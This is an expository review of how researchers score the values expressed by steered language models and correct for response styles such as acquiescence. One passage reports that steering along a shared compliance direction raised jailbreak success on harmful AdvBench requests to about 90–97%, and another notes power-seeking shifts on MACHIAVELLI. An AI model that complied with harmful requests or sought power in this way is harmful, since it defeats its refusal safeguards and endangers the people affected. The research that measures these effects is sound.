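# Correcting for response style when scoring the values expressed in language model outputs

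## Values, value scores and the problem of a general rise

Value steering means changing a language model's behaviour so that its output reflects a chosen value, such as achievement or tradition, more or less strongly. People ask language models (programs that learn from large amounts of text to write new text) for advice about careers, families and quarrels, where a good answer depends partly on what the person cares about. Researchers therefore try to fit a model to its user's values. To check whether this worked, they score the model on a list of values before and after steering, and look first at the target value, the one they meant to change.

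When researchers try to strengthen a value in a language model, its score usually rises, but the scores of other values may rise too. A general rise, in which the scores of all values go up together, can increase the target value's score by a large fraction of a point without changing its position relative to the others. Whether that counts as success depends on what a value is and what a score measures, and research on language models relies on psychology to answer both questions.

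### Values as ranked goals

Many steering studies take their list of values from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, who published his theory in 1992. *Refining the Theory of Basic Individual Values* (Schwartz, Cieciuch and colleagues, 2012) repeats the definition of a basic value as a goal that holds across situations, varies in importance and serves as a guiding principle in a person's life. Honesty, for example, can matter at work, in sport and among friends, unlike an opinion about rising prices.

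People also rank their values, and the ranking affects what they do. In *A Proposal for Measuring Value Orientations across Nations*, Schwartz gives the example of going to church, which may serve tradition, conformity, security and benevolence at the expense of hedonism, self-direction and stimulation. Someone who cares a lot about tradition may still stay home on Sunday because pleasure and independence matter more to them. Predicting the choice requires knowing the value priority, which is how important a value is relative to the same person's other values. Value expression, by contrast, is how strongly an answer or a text reflects a value, so a text can express achievement strongly and still express benevolence more strongly.

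The original theory has ten values. The revision of 2012 divides several of them.

| Value | The goal | Narrower values in the revision |
|---|---|---|
| Power | Status, and control over people and resources | Dominance; resources |
| Achievement | Personal success by social standards | (undivided) |
| Hedonism | Pleasure for oneself | (undivided) |
| Stimulation | Excitement, novelty and challenge | (undivided) |
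| Self-direction | Independent thought and action | Thought; action |
| Universalism | Tolerance and protection for all people and for nature | Concern; nature; tolerance |
| Benevolence | The welfare of people one is close to | Dependability; caring |
| Tradition | Respect for the customs of one's culture or religion | (undivided) |
| Conformity | Not upsetting others or breaking social norms | Rules; interpersonal |
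| Security | Safety and stability of society, relationships and self | Personal; societal |

Two further values, face (protecting one's public image) and humility, bring the total to nineteen. The finer division can improve prediction. Schwartz and his co-authors cite a study in Italy, Spain and Germany in which concern for the security of society strongly predicted a belief that immigration has bad consequences, while concern for one's own safety did not predict it at all.

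The table lists the values in their order around a circle, so Security, in the last row, is next to Power, in the first. Neighbouring values are compatible, so one action can serve both. For example, a person who seeks success will often gain by seeking authority as well. Values on opposite sides conflict. Achievement is opposite Benevolence because pursuing one's own success tends to get in the way of helping others, and Stimulation is opposite Security and Tradition. Compatibility decreases gradually with distance around the circle, and the theory specifies only the order of the values, not the spacing between them. Schwartz and Cieciuch (2022) analysed the answers of 53,472 people in 49 cultural groups and found the nineteen values in the predicted order.

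### The questionnaire

Those answers came from the Portrait Values Questionnaire, or PVQ. Each item describes a person by something that person finds important, without using the word "value", and the respondent marks how similar the person is to them. The current long version has 57 items, three for each of the nineteen values, and six labelled answers, from 1 (not like me at all) to 6 (very much like me). A respondent's score on a value is the average of the three answers. Two of the labels express dissimilarity and four express similarity, because people tend to think it desirable to find values important, so the scale needs finer distinctions at the upper end.

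The PVQ has no reverse-worded items. A reverse-worded item for achievement would describe somebody who does not care about success, and agreeing with it would lower the achievement score. The newest short version, which Sommer, Dorer and colleagues (2025) print in full in *Revision and Cross-cultural Adaptation of the Human Values Scale for Self-completion Modes*, has none either. All twenty of its items open with the words "It is important to this person". A few contain a "never", as in never being humiliated, but agreement still counts toward the value.

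A respondent who ticks "like me" for every item scores high on everything, including values that the theory places in conflict. This tendency to agree with statements regardless of their content, which psychologists call acquiescence, is one reason two people with the same priorities can have quite different scores. Schwartz reports that some respondents rate most values as highly important, while others keep to the middle of the scale. He considers it critical to correct for this before comparing people, for instance by centering each person's answers on that person's own mean.

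### Two ways of scoring a model

The most direct way to score a model is to give it the questionnaire. In *Exploring the Manifestation of Schwartz's Basic Human Values in Large Language Models*, Hyland, Newsham and Prince put the 57 items to GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, hundreds of times. Universalism and benevolence were near the top of its profile, the full set of scores that a person or a model has in one condition, and power was at the bottom. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) applies the same idea on a much larger scale, putting items from the World Values Survey to 106 models in about 31.8 million queries. It marks each item as counting for or against one or more of Schwartz's ten values, so, unlike in the PVQ, agreement does not always raise a score.

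The other way is to let the model write and then score the text. *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles* (Poole and Jahanbakhsh, 2026) uses a model rater, a second language model that receives short definitions of the nineteen values and rates how strongly a piece of advice reflects each one, from 1 to 6. This comes closer to what users see. It also moves the judgement from the model under study to the rater, and a rater that scores emphatic prose too high may inflate the scores for all nineteen values at once.

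Steering can raise a value's score by different amounts on a questionnaire and in free answers. Han, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression*, steered models toward each of the ten values in turn and scored them both ways. With the stronger of their two main steering methods, the target value's score rose on average by 2.44 points on the six-point English questionnaire, but by only 1.12 points when a model rated free answers from 0 to 10.

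### Three kinds of steering

The simplest kind is a prompt. Abbo and Belpaeme (2025), in *Prompt-Based Value Steering of Large Language Models*, had an open model continue a thousand everyday dialogues, first with a plain request for a short response and then with a request for one that aligns with a named value. A classifier marked whether the value was present. Their score, which runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when responses gain or keep the value, rose from 0.57 to 0.83 on average and from 0.57 to 0.93 for achievement. But when the prompt named achievement, they scored the output only for achievement, so we can't tell from this result whether power or benevolence also rose. Other prompts are more elaborate. Hyland and his co-authors give the model a persona that holds the value, and *VALUEFLOW* (2026) uses instructions at four strengths, from strongly valuing something to strongly rejecting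 it.

Activation steering changes the model's internal state rather than its prompt. As a model writes, each layer produces a list of numbers, called activations, for every word or piece of a word. Han and colleagues collected a model's answers to thousands of real user questions and sorted them by whether they expressed a given value. They averaged the activations in each group and subtracted one average from the other. The difference is a vector *v*, a direction in the space of activations associated with expressing the value. When the model later wrote new text, they replaced the activations *a* at a chosen layer with *a* + α*v*, where α sets the strength of the steering. A larger α raised the questionnaire score but worsened the model's performance on a test of general knowledge, so they used the largest α that reduced the score on that test by fewer than five points.

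Light fine-tuning adds a little to what the model has learned. Poole and Jahanbakhsh kept the original model fixed and trained a small set of extra weights, called a LoRA adapter, for each value. They trained each adapter on pairs of answers to the same dilemma, one that strongly expresses the value and one that does not. The training method, direct preference optimization (DPO), makes the first kind of answer more likely relative to the second. The adapter can then be switched on for users who rank that value highly. The researchers also combined adapters, and activation vectors, with prompts naming the values that mattered for the question, which worked better than either part alone.

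### The same gain with two different results

In this invented example, a model has the scores in the first column below, on a scale from 1 to 6. Two teams steer it toward Achievement by different methods, producing model A and model B.

| Value | Baseline | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benevolence | 4.5 | 5.3 | 4.4 |
| Security | 4.0 | 4.8 | 3.9 |
| Achievement (target) | 3.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
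| Power | 2.0 | 2.8 | 2.1 |

If both teams reported only the gain of 1.0 on the target, their results would look identical. In model A, Achievement stayed in third place after steering. Every other score rose by 0.8, so the gap between Achievement and Benevolence shrank only from 1.0 to 0.8. In model B, the other scores hardly moved, and Achievement overtook Security and, narrowly, Benevolence.

The circle gives another reason to be suspicious of model A. The theory predicts some spillover, a change in values other than the target, so spillover is not in itself a fault. Power is next to Achievement, so a model that has really turned toward success might well express more of it. Benevolence is on the far side of the circle and should stay level or fall, but in model A it rises exactly as much as Power does.

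A pattern like this can arise without any steering. Hyland and colleagues compared several ways of presenting the same 57 items to the same model. When they asked the items one after another in a single conversation, instead of each in a separate prompt, seventeen of the nineteen average scores were higher, and the mean over all nineteen rose by about 0.7 points. The score for the security of society rose from 1.71 to 4.28. The rise was too uneven across values to be purely a shift of the whole scale, but it was large enough to make a one-point gain on a single value hard to interpret without the other scores.

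The difference between the two models matters most when researchers say they have aligned a model to a user's priorities. A user might put achievement first, benevolence second and security third, and ask whether to accept a promotion that would leave less time for an ailing father. If the scores carry over to the advice, model A's advice will be more positive about ambition than before, and even more positive about looking after the father. The user wanted achievement to count for more than benevolence, but model A still weighs the two in nearly the old proportion, with more emphasis on both.

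Poole and Jahanbakhsh define alignment in this relative sense, as a match between the order of the values in a response and their order in the user's own PVQ profile. Their main measure is a rank correlation, which is 1 when the two orders are identical and around 0 when they are unrelated. It rose from 0.13 for the unsteered model to 0.52 for the adapters combined with prompts. A general rise that left the order of the values unchanged could not have produced that improvement. By the same measure, model A would be no closer to the imagined user than the baseline.

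Average gains on the target value, like those Han and colleagues found on the questionnaire, support only the narrower claim that steering makes a model express that value more. Han and colleagues also tested their vectors on dilemmas that set one value against another, but the questionnaire gains alone would fit either model in the table. In *Spillover-Aware Multi-Value Steering for Pluralistic LLM Alignment*, Pan, Barron and colleagues (2026) go further and say that earlier work on activation steering reports the effect on the target and never measures the other values. They are concerned with users who want different mixtures of values. If every steering request produces the same overall increase, the mixture a user asks for makes no difference.

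None of this makes model A's scores false. Someone who only wanted text that expressed more ambition would have got it. A high level across all values is not necessarily an artefact either. Borg and Bardi (2016), in *Should ratings of the importance of personal values be centered?*, argue that people who rate all values highly may really be more guided by values than others are. Something similar could be true of a model whose writing now emphasises all values more. Even then, Achievement would rank third in model A, behind Benevolence and Security.

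## Agreeing with everything: response styles in questionnaires

T. F. Lentz wrote about acquiescence in personality tests in 1938, and survey researchers have since described several related tendencies to use a rating scale in a certain way regardless of the items' content. They call these tendencies response styles. Because a response style can change every score in a profile, psychologists needed ways to measure it.

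### What each style does to a profile

*Response Styles in Survey Research* (Van Vaerenbergh and Thomas) lists eight styles, but most research concerns a few of them. People with an acquiescent style agree with most items, and people with a disacquiescent style disagree with most of them. Extreme responders favor the ends of the scale, and midpoint responders favor its middle.

Socially desirable responding means choosing the answer that makes one look good. Because it depends on an item's content, Baumgartner and Weijters, in *Methodological issues in cross-cultural research*, treat it separately from the styles that don't depend on content. It has an egoistic form, in which people overrate their abilities, and a moralistic form, in which they exaggerate how closely they follow social norms.

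The table applies each habit to an invented profile on a scale from 1 to 6.

| Value | No style | Acquiescence (shift) | Extreme responding (stretch) | Midpoint responding (squeeze) | Socially desirable responding (selective lift) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benevolence | 4.5 | 5.3 | 4.9 | 4.1 | 5.3 |
| Security | 4.0 | 4.8 | 4.2 | 3.8 | 4.4 |
| Achievement | 3.5 | 4.3 | 3.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Power | 2.0 | 2.8 | 1.4 | 2.6 | 1.6 |

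Acquiescence raises every score by 0.8 and leaves the gaps between values unchanged. Extreme responding moves scores away from the middle of the scale, 3.5, so Benevolence rises and Power falls. Midpoint responding moves scores toward 3.5. The PVQ has no exact middle because it offers six answers, so a midpoint responder would mostly tick 3 and 4. In the last column, a moralistic respondent exaggerates the values that others admire and plays down Power.

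Subtracting each respondent's mean would undo the shift but leave the stretch, the squeeze and most of the selective lift. The stretched profile and the desirable one also look alike, because the admired values were already the highest. The styles are even harder to tell apart in real data, because most people find most values important. An extreme responder therefore ticks 6 far more often than 1 and is easy to mistake for an acquiescent one.

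Response styles also create correlations between largely unrelated answers. Van Vaerenbergh and Thomas cite a marketing study by Baumgartner and Steenkamp in which ethnocentrism correlated 0.28 with concern about health, although there was no theoretical reason to expect a link. Correcting for response styles reduced this correlation to 0.02. It also reduced the correlation between concern about health and concern about quality, which theory does predict, from 0.40 to 0.20. Correlations created by response styles are a particular problem for Schwartz's circle, because a general tendency to agree makes opposite values look compatible.

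### A statement and its reversal

Researchers can detect acquiescence by asking about the same thing in opposite directions. Baumgartner and Weijters give an example from a scale of consumer ethnocentrism, the belief that people should buy domestic products. A strongly ethnocentric person should reject the statement "I like buying foreign products". Someone who agrees with both this and the ethnocentric statements may be agreeing out of habit.

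Suppose a questionnaire has two items on achievement, "Success matters to this person" and "This person does not care about success", with answers from 1 to 6. We reverse the second answer by subtracting it from 7. The achievement score is the average of the first answer and the reversed second answer. The acquiescence score is the average of the two original answers minus 3.5.

| Respondent | "Success matters" | "Does not care about success" | Achievement | Acquiescence |
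|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 5 | 2 | 5 | 0 |
| Ben | 6 | 5 | 4 | +2 |

On the first item alone, Ben seems to care more about success than Ana. Scoring both items puts Ana a point higher and shows that Ben has a strong tendency to agree.

A single pair is weak evidence, since Ben may have misread an item. Researchers therefore average over many items, half worded in each direction, so that a respondent's real opinions cancel out and the tendency to agree remains. *Acquiescent and Socially Desirable Response Styles in Cross-Cultural Value Surveys* (He, Dominguez Espinosa and colleagues, 2014) does this for whole countries. For six scales with items in both directions, it calculates the share of agreeing answers separately for positive and negative items and averages the two. It adds three indexes from surveys without such balance. The nine indexes ranked countries similarly enough to combine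 into one, with a reliability of 0.87 (1 is perfect).

A factor model does the same job statistically, by explaining many answers with a few unobserved quantities called factors. For person *i* and item *j*, the model is

*x*ᵢⱼ = τⱼ + λⱼ*v*ᵢ + *a*ᵢ + *e*ᵢⱼ

Here *x* is the answer, τ is the usual level of answers to the item, *v* is the importance of the value to the person, and *e* is whatever remains. The loading λ measures how strongly the value is linked to the answer, and is positive for ordinary items and negative for reversed ones. The extra factor *a*, acquiescence, has a loading of 1 on every item because the model assumes that a habit of agreeing raises answers to ordinary and reversed items equally. Van Vaerenbergh and Thomas point out that this model requires balanced items and doesn't control for extreme or midpoint responding.

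Reversed items are hard to write, and people may think of different facts when answering them than when answering the originals. Wong, Rindfleisch and Burroughs, whose work Baumgartner and Weijters summarise, gave a materialism scale to over 800 adults in the United States, Singapore, Thailand, Japan and Korea. East Asian respondents tended to agree with both an item and its reversal, which the researchers attributed to a greater tolerance of contradiction. If that's right, some double agreement reflects people's opinions on the topic, and correcting for acquiescence would remove part of those opinions. Replacing statements with questions, such as how much one admires people who own expensive homes, reduced the problem.

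### Why the PVQ cannot separate style from importance

Without reversed items, every λ in the model is positive. If they all equal 1, for example, raising all of a respondent's values by half a point and lowering that respondent's acquiescence by half a point leaves the predicted answers unchanged. We therefore can't tell from the data whether someone with high scores finds everything important or just agrees a lot. A reversed item would let us distinguish the two, because the same change would lower the predicted answer to that item by a full point.

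Researchers who work with the PVQ have to make an assumption instead. Schwartz assumes that one person can't have more values than another, so differences in people's average ratings reflect how they use the scale. Borg and Bardi reject this assumption because they think some people really are more guided by values than others.

The assumption can be hard to notice when it is part of a statistical model. Strack and Dobewall (2012), in *The Value Structure in Socioeconomically Less Developed European Countries*, analysed a 21-item version of the PVQ in 98 samples from 33 countries. Their model had one factor with a loading of 1 on every item, which they called acquiescence, and two factors that contrasted opposite sides of the value circle. The acquiescence factor accounted for 12% (Belgium in 2006) to 32% (Turkey in 2008) of the variance. But because the other two factors are contrasts, the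 acquiescence factor captures anything that raises all the answers together, including a real belief that everything on the list matters.

Some outside evidence suggests that part of this common level is style. He and colleagues compared their acquiescence index with country scores from the Schwartz Value Survey, an older questionnaire than the PVQ. All seven raw value scores correlated positively with acquiescence, even hierarchy (0.51) and egalitarianism (0.64), which are nearly opposites. Most of the index came from questions about other topics, so a belief that values are important can't easily explain these correlations. They are based on country averages, though, so we can't infer from them how to interpret one person's high scores.

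### Items with nothing in common

A researcher who can't reverse the value items can add items on unrelated subjects. If a respondent agrees with a dozen of these, no single opinion explains the agreement. Survey researchers call such items representative indicators of response style. Van Vaerenbergh and Thomas recommend five per style in ordinary studies and ten to fourteen in studies of the styles themselves. The answers give separate measures of acquiescence, extreme responding and midpoint responding, which researchers can use as control variables.

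Mayer and Siegenthaler (2017), in *Controlling for Culture-Specific Response Styles in the Value of Children Study*, corrected for response style when comparing the importance of family among mothers in sixteen cultural groups. From 83 items, they selected sets of twelve with low correlations. To measure acquiescence, they counted each 5 on the five-point scale twice and each 4 once, then divided the total by the number of items. To measure extreme responding, they used the share of 1s and 5s. Culture explained 23% of the variance in family values before correction and between about 8% and 15% afterwards, depending on the method.

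Most groups kept roughly the same rank on how much they value family after the scores were corrected, but Russian mothers did not. They were in the lower half on the raw scores. Subtracting each person's mean on the twelve items and dividing by the spread of those answers moved them to first place. Using the acquiescence index as a control variable instead put them only around the middle.

The choice of items used for the correction also matters. *Controlling for Culture-Specific Response Bias using Ipsatization and Response Style Indicators* (Mayer, 2015) compared centering the family scores on fifteen randomly chosen items with centering them on the whole questionnaire. Across the eight countries with an independent measure of family values, the mothers' scores correlated 0.94 with that measure both before correction and after centering on the fifteen items, but only 0.63 after centering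 on the whole questionnaire. Mayer concludes that the whole-questionnaire mean mixes content with style. Baumgartner and Weijters likewise advise against measuring style with the items under study, unless those include reversed items.

### Anchoring vignettes and a comparison in sixteen countries

Anchoring vignettes are short descriptions of invented people, whom respondents rate on the same scale they use for themselves. Suppose a vignette describes someone who works most weekends to win a promotion. One respondent gives this person a 6 for achievement and another gives a 4. If both rate themselves 5, the first is claiming to be less ambitious than the person in the vignette and the second more ambitious. The researcher can rescore each self-rating relative to the same respondent's rating of the vignette. This assumes that both respondents understood the vignette in the same way.

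He, Van de Vijver and colleagues compared vignettes with other corrections in *On Enhancing the Cross-Cultural Comparability of Likert-Scale Personality and Value Measures* (2017), using answers from university students in sixteen countries. The other corrections included direct measures of response style, item parcelling (averaging small groups of items before analysis) and ipsatization (any rescoring of answers relative to the respondent's own average).

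The first comparison was of internal consistency, the degree to which items meant to measure the same thing agree. Correcting with vignettes raised it above that of the raw scores, while every other correction lowered it, most notably ipsatization. A drop isn't necessarily a fault, because acquiescence makes all the items on an unbalanced scale agree more, and a correction that removed only acquiescence would also lower internal consistency.

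The results of the comparability tests are harder to dismiss. Comparing averages between countries requires scalar invariance, which means that people with the same level of a trait give the same answers on average wherever they live. No correction achieved it. Vignettes and parcelling brought the data slightly closer, correcting for response style made no difference, and ipsatization made comparability worse. The vignettes also did not work the same way in every country. The researchers advise caution with all of these procedures.

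The null result for style correction is weaker than it looks. Baumgartner and Weijters explain that invariance tests often can't detect a bias that is the same for all items, and acquiescence is roughly that kind of bias. Style correction was also the only procedure that appeared to improve how country scores for conscientiousness related to outside measures.

### How much response styles matter

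Psychologists have argued about whether response styles reflect personality since at least 1965, when Leonard Rorer rejected the idea in "The great response-style myth". Van Vaerenbergh and Thomas counter with evidence that people's styles persist through a questionnaire, between surveys a year apart and, for acquiescence, over four years. *Response styles in factual items* reports that the same kinds of style also appear when adults answer factual questions, where one might expect less room for them.

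But stability alone doesn't show that a measure captures response style, because opinions are stable too. Different measures of acquiescence also agree poorly. De Beuckelaer, Weijters and Rutten, as described by Van Vaerenbergh and Thomas, compared an index based on unrelated items with one based on the ordinary survey items. The two indices gave the same average level of acquiescence but correlated weakly, so they often identified different people as acquiescent.

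Estimates of the size of the effect also vary. In *Does Correction for Measurement Error Have an Effect on the Structure*, Lilleoja and Saris (2015) studied the 40-item PVQ in Estonia, using a program that predicts a question's quality from earlier experiments on thousands of other questions. Their average figures imply that a shared answer format adds about 0.09 to the correlation between any two items. The acquiescence factor in Strack and Dobewall's analysis would add between 0.12 and 0.32. The questionnaires and samples differ, so we can't simply subtract one figure from the other, but the gap is what we would expect if part of the common level were real rather than a response style.

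The case for correction is strongest when groups differ in response style and their answers can be checked against behaviour. He and colleagues cite a study by Van Herk, Poortinga and Verhallen, in which respondents in Southern Europe agreed more than those in Western Europe and reported liking products more and intending to buy more of them. They did not buy more, so their higher scores were a bias. In other cases, a tendency to agree may be part of a real cultural difference, such as a habit of keeping harmony in conversation, and a full correction would remove it.

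### Do language models acquiesce?

*Do LLMs exhibit human-like response biases?* (Tjuatja, Chen and colleagues, 2023) was the first study to test models for acquiescence. It checked nine models for several biases known from surveys. The models generally did not behave like people, particularly after reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards answers people prefer. The acquiescence test used only 176 questions. The researchers reworded each as a yes/no question with a phrase such as "wouldn't you say", which makes it unclear whether "yes" or "no" expresses agreement.

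Braun (2025) ran a much larger test in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, with about 38,000 question variations for each of five models. The questions came from nine tasks on legal texts, seven in English, one in German and one in Polish. Braun phrased each question in five ways. The neutral version offered two options, such as "valid" and "void". Another version asked whether the clause was valid. The other three asked whether the model agreed that it was valid, using the words "agree", "don't you agree" or "disagree".

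When Braun replaced the neutral question with a plain yes/no question in English, the number of answers rejecting the first option rose by between 31% and 203%, depending on the model. An acquiescent model would have accepted it more often. In four of the five models, "no" was also more frequent after "do you disagree" than the second option had been after the neutral question. Braun concludes that the models lean toward the word "no", whether it means agreement or disagreement. In German and Polish there was no clear pattern.

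The conclusion about the word "no" depends on the comparison. Answering "no" to "do you disagree that this clause is valid" means that the clause is valid, so it corresponds to the first option. Gemma 2, a Google model, answered "no" 1,605 times. That is almost four times as often as it chose the second option in the neutral version (409), but only about half as often as it chose the first (2,985). The "agree" and "disagree" questions are a statement and its reversal, like the pair that Ana and Ben answered. A model with consistent opinions and no lean would say "yes" to half of them overall. The table gives the shares calculated from Braun's English counts.

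| Model | Chose first option, neutral | "Yes" to "do you agree" | "Yes" to "do you disagree" | "Yes" over both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 86% | 67% | 59% | 63% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 80% | 42% | 78% | 60% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 88% | 75% | 53% | 64% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 52% | 38% | 92% | 65% |
| GPT-4o | 63% | 42% | 57% | 49% |

By this balanced measure, four of the models lean toward "yes" and GPT-4o barely leans either way. All five accepted the first option less often under both wordings than in the neutral version. This looks more like reluctance to endorse the proposed answer than a preference for a particular word. The neutral version also always named that option first, which may have led the models to choose it more often there.

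These models are several generations old, and the questions have correct answers, unlike items about values. *Plausible but Not Valid* (Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė, 2026) is newer and closer to a values questionnaire. In it, 37 models answered 68 questionnaire items in the role of real Lithuanian employees. The models' answers varied less than the employees' did, with a spread within one questionnaire of 0.79 points compared with 1.19. An explicit instruction to avoid bias did not close the gap.

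Models can also give socially desirable answers. In *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs*, Okada, Furukawa and Bunji (2026) gave nine models fifty invented personas and asked them to fill in a personality questionnaire twice, once honestly and once to make the best possible impression. On an ordinary rating scale, the scores shifted strongly in the desirable direction. The shift was substantially smaller when the models had to choose between equally desirable statements. This design measures how far models can shift their answers when asked to, and social desirability may affect their answers less when nobody asks.

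### Whether a human correction transfers

Most corrections for people are meant for comparing respondents, but a steering study compares one model with itself before and after steering. In the factor model, the change in an answer is λ times the change in *v*, plus the change in *a*. If a model agrees too much, but equally so in both conditions, its acquiescence cancels out and the gain on the target value needs no correction. The gain does need correction if steering itself makes the model agree more.

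Balanced items can detect a tendency either to accept or to reject statements, but a tendency that depends on the wording is harder to handle. Llama 3.3 answered "yes" to 38% of the "agree" questions and 92% of the "disagree" questions. A single acquiescence score can't describe that difference well because it has the same effect on every item. Reversed items that avoid negation, such as the one about liking foreign products, are probably safer than items with "disagree" or "does not".

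A profile squeezed toward the midpoint needs a different correction. *People Are Not Just Their Countries* (2026) illustrates the problem with an artificial model that always gives the exact midpoint and so has no opinions. Its measured agreement with Europeans still varied between social groups, because people who give moderate answers are closer to the midpoint. If steering made a model's answers less cautious, scores above the midpoint would rise and scores below it would fall. Subtracting the profile mean would not remove this effect.

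Measuring acquiescence with unrelated items is probably the method that transfers best to language models. A dozen extra questions take up people's time and patience, but a researcher can give a model hundreds in separate prompts, before and after steering. Suppose that steering toward achievement raised all nineteen value scores by 0.8 points. If agreement with statements about weather, furniture and train timetables rose by about as much, acquiescence would be the likely explanation. If it did not rise, the researcher would need another explanation, such as socially desirable responding or a real increase in how strongly the model endorses values in general.

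## How steering and text raters can raise every value score

A model that writes advice has no questionnaire items to agree with, so it can't acquiesce in the strict sense. The equivalent in free text is anything that raises an answer's scores on all values, regardless of which value the answer favours. Such an effect can arise when researchers extract a steering vector, when the steered model writes, or when somebody rates the answer.

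### What a difference of means contains

Each value vector in the study by Han and colleagues is the difference between the average activations of two groups of answers. If *ā*(*r*) is the average over all the tokens (words or pieces of words) in one answer *r*, then

*v* = mean of *ā*(*r*) over answers that express the value − mean of *ā*(*r*) over answers that do not

Averaging over thousands of answers removes random differences between the two groups, but not systematic ones. In the example pair from Han and colleagues, the answer that expresses achievement is a numbered list of ways to earn a higher salary, while the other is a paragraph about separating self-worth from productivity, so they differ in topic and layout as well as in the value. If answers that express a value are usually lists of advice, the vector will also make the model write lists of advice.

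A more important difference is that one group may discuss values more than the other. Suppose that the mean activation of text expressing value *s* is *m* + *g* + *u*ₛ. Here *m* is common to all text, *g* to all text that speaks about values, and *u*ₛ only to text about this value. Suppose also that a share *q* of the comparison answers express some other value and the rest express none. Then

*v*ₛ = (1 − *q*)*g* + *u*ₛ − *qū*

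where *ū* is the average of the specific parts of those other values. With a neutral comparison group (*q* = 0), every vector contains *g* in full, and steering toward achievement also makes the model speak about values in general. If every comparison answer expresses another value (*q* = 1), *g* cancels out. The study by Han and colleagues probably lies in between, because the researchers selected questions relevant to Schwartz's values. The paragraph on self-worth, for instance, recommends self-compassion and rest, so it is hardly neutral.

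Researchers can therefore reduce *g* by choosing a different comparison group. *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors* (2025) describes a common variant that subtracts the mean of the whole dataset, which reduces the influence of the model's general biases. Subtracting that mean would remove most of *g* if most of the dataset expressed some value. Poole and Jahanbakhsh come close to *q* = 1 by using dilemmas between two values, so the answer that does not express achievement usually expresses a rival value.

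We can't observe *g* directly, but there is evidence that differences of means mix several concepts. *Disentangling Steering Vectors* (2026) split such vectors into simpler ones and compared the concepts each steered a model toward. The original vectors produced a broad mixture of topics, while each simpler vector produced a more uniform set. But the data concerned safety and medicine, not values.

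### A shared tendency to follow instructions

Han and colleagues extracted two vectors for each value. The "intrinsic" vector came from answers the model gave without a system prompt (a standing instruction at the start of a conversation). The "prompted" vector came from answers it gave when a system prompt told it to hold the value.

Subtracting the intrinsic vector from the prompted one left similar remainders for all ten values, with an average cosine similarity of 0.476 (1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions). This is probably because of how the answers were sorted. When a prompt tells the model to value stimulation, the answers that express stimulation are mostly those in which the model followed the prompt. The same is true for the other nine values, so each prompted vector partly separates answers that follow the prompt from answers that don't.

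To test this, the researchers steered models along the average remainder while giving them harmful requests and a system prompt that encouraged compliance. On AdvBench, a collection of such requests, the share of successful attacks rose from 13.3% to 97.2% for Llama 3.1 8B and from 27.0% to 89.0% for Qwen2.5 7B. Steering in the same direction also helped models follow instructions about grammatical gender in translation, but it did little for strict formatting tasks that seemed beyond the models' abilities.

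This direction is the closest thing to acquiescence that anyone has found in a value vector. A more compliant model might accept more of a questionnaire's descriptions as like itself. It is less clear that compliance would raise every value score in free text, since the model might answer the user's question more directly instead.

Han and colleagues also removed the part of each vector that overlapped with the other and steered with the rest, to see what each kind of vector contributes. The table shows the gain on the target value for Qwen2.5 7B, averaged over ten values and five languages.

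| Steering vector | Questionnaire (6-point scale) | Free answers (0 to 10) |
|---|---|---|
| Intrinsic | +1.74 | +0.98 |
| Prompted | +2.21 | +1.04 |
| Intrinsic, without the overlap | +0.47 | +0.48 |
| Prompted, without the overlap | +1.62 | +0.52 |

Without the overlap between them, the prompted vector kept 73% of its gain on the questionnaire and 50% in free answers, while the intrinsic vector kept 27% and 49%. Something specific to prompting therefore contributes heavily to the questionnaire gains but has no special advantage in free text. It may plausibly be compliance, but what remains of the prompted vector also contains words closely tied to the value. The table covers only the target value, so it doesn't show whether the other nine rose.

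The vectors contain more than a general component. In MACHIAVELLI, a benchmark that measures power-seeking and ethical violations, the prompted vector for power raised power-seeking by 11.3%, while the one for benevolence lowered it by 3.1%. If the vectors contained only a general component, both would have changed power-seeking in the same direction.

But a vector can have both a part specific to one value and a part shared with vectors for other values. The prompted power vector had a cosine similarity of 0.23 with a separately derived altruism vector, which came from persona prompts. The intrinsic power vector's similarity with the same altruism vector was 0.03. Power and altruism are nearly opposites, so the higher figure suggests that prompting adds something common to both vectors.

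Han and colleagues also found that the directions shared by each value's two vectors form a pattern resembling Schwartz's circle. This pattern doesn't rule out a large *g*, because their method, principal component analysis, normally begins by subtracting the average of all ten directions, which would remove anything they have in common.

### What the steered model writes

A vector changes a text's score by changing its words. Han and colleagues calculated which words each vector makes more likely. The prompted vectors mainly raised the probability of a few standard terms, such as "success" for achievement, while the intrinsic vectors did so for a broader range of words. In answers steered toward achievement, frequent words included "achievement", "growth" and "goals" with the prompted vector, and "work", "project" and "high" with the intrinsic one.

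The narrow vocabulary doesn't come only from repeating the prompt's words. When the researchers repeated the extraction with prompts that described the relevant behaviour without naming the value, their measure of how widely a vector spreads probability over words rose only from 0.141 to 0.159, compared with 0.313 for the intrinsic vectors.

This measure doesn't distinguish a broad vocabulary for achievement from one that covers all ten values. Still, many ordinary words suit several values. A rater could take "growth" as a sign of achievement, self-direction or an interest in money.

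Steering can also make an answer more emphatic. In one dilemma, Emily, a team leader, must decide whether to ask Jake, who has problems at home, to work overtime before a deadline. The unsteered model suggested a private conversation, flexible hours and perhaps a later deadline. After steering toward benevolence, it said Emily should not ask him, then listed flexible hours, counselling or time off, and a new division of work that would let the team meet the deadline without harming anyone's health.

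The two answers recommend much the same thing, in 61 and 64 words. But a rater looking for security could now cite the team's health, and one looking for achievement could cite meeting the deadline. Matching the answers for length would not remove that difference.

In other cases length may matter more, because a longer answer has room for more considerations. Poole and Jahanbakhsh first trained adapters on short answers, but the steered models wrote answers too brief to deal with the dilemmas, so the researchers had GPT-4o expand the training answers. This suggests that an adapter can learn length along with the value, so any change in length after fine-tuning is worth reporting next to the value scores.

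### Counting value words

Text raters had to deal with unequal base rates before language models were used for rating. In *What does ChatGPT return about human values?*, Fischer, Luczak-Roesch and Karl (2023) had the model behind ChatGPT elaborate on each of the 57 PVQ items five times. They scored the responses by counting words from a dictionary of 1,068, each assigned to one of Schwartz's ten values.

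Words for universalism appeared more than four times as often as words for tradition (1,385 times against 322), although universalism has only three times as many items. The model may favour universalism, or words such as "society" may be common in any English text. The dictionary also has 140 words for self-direction but only 85 for security, so some values have more chances to be counted.

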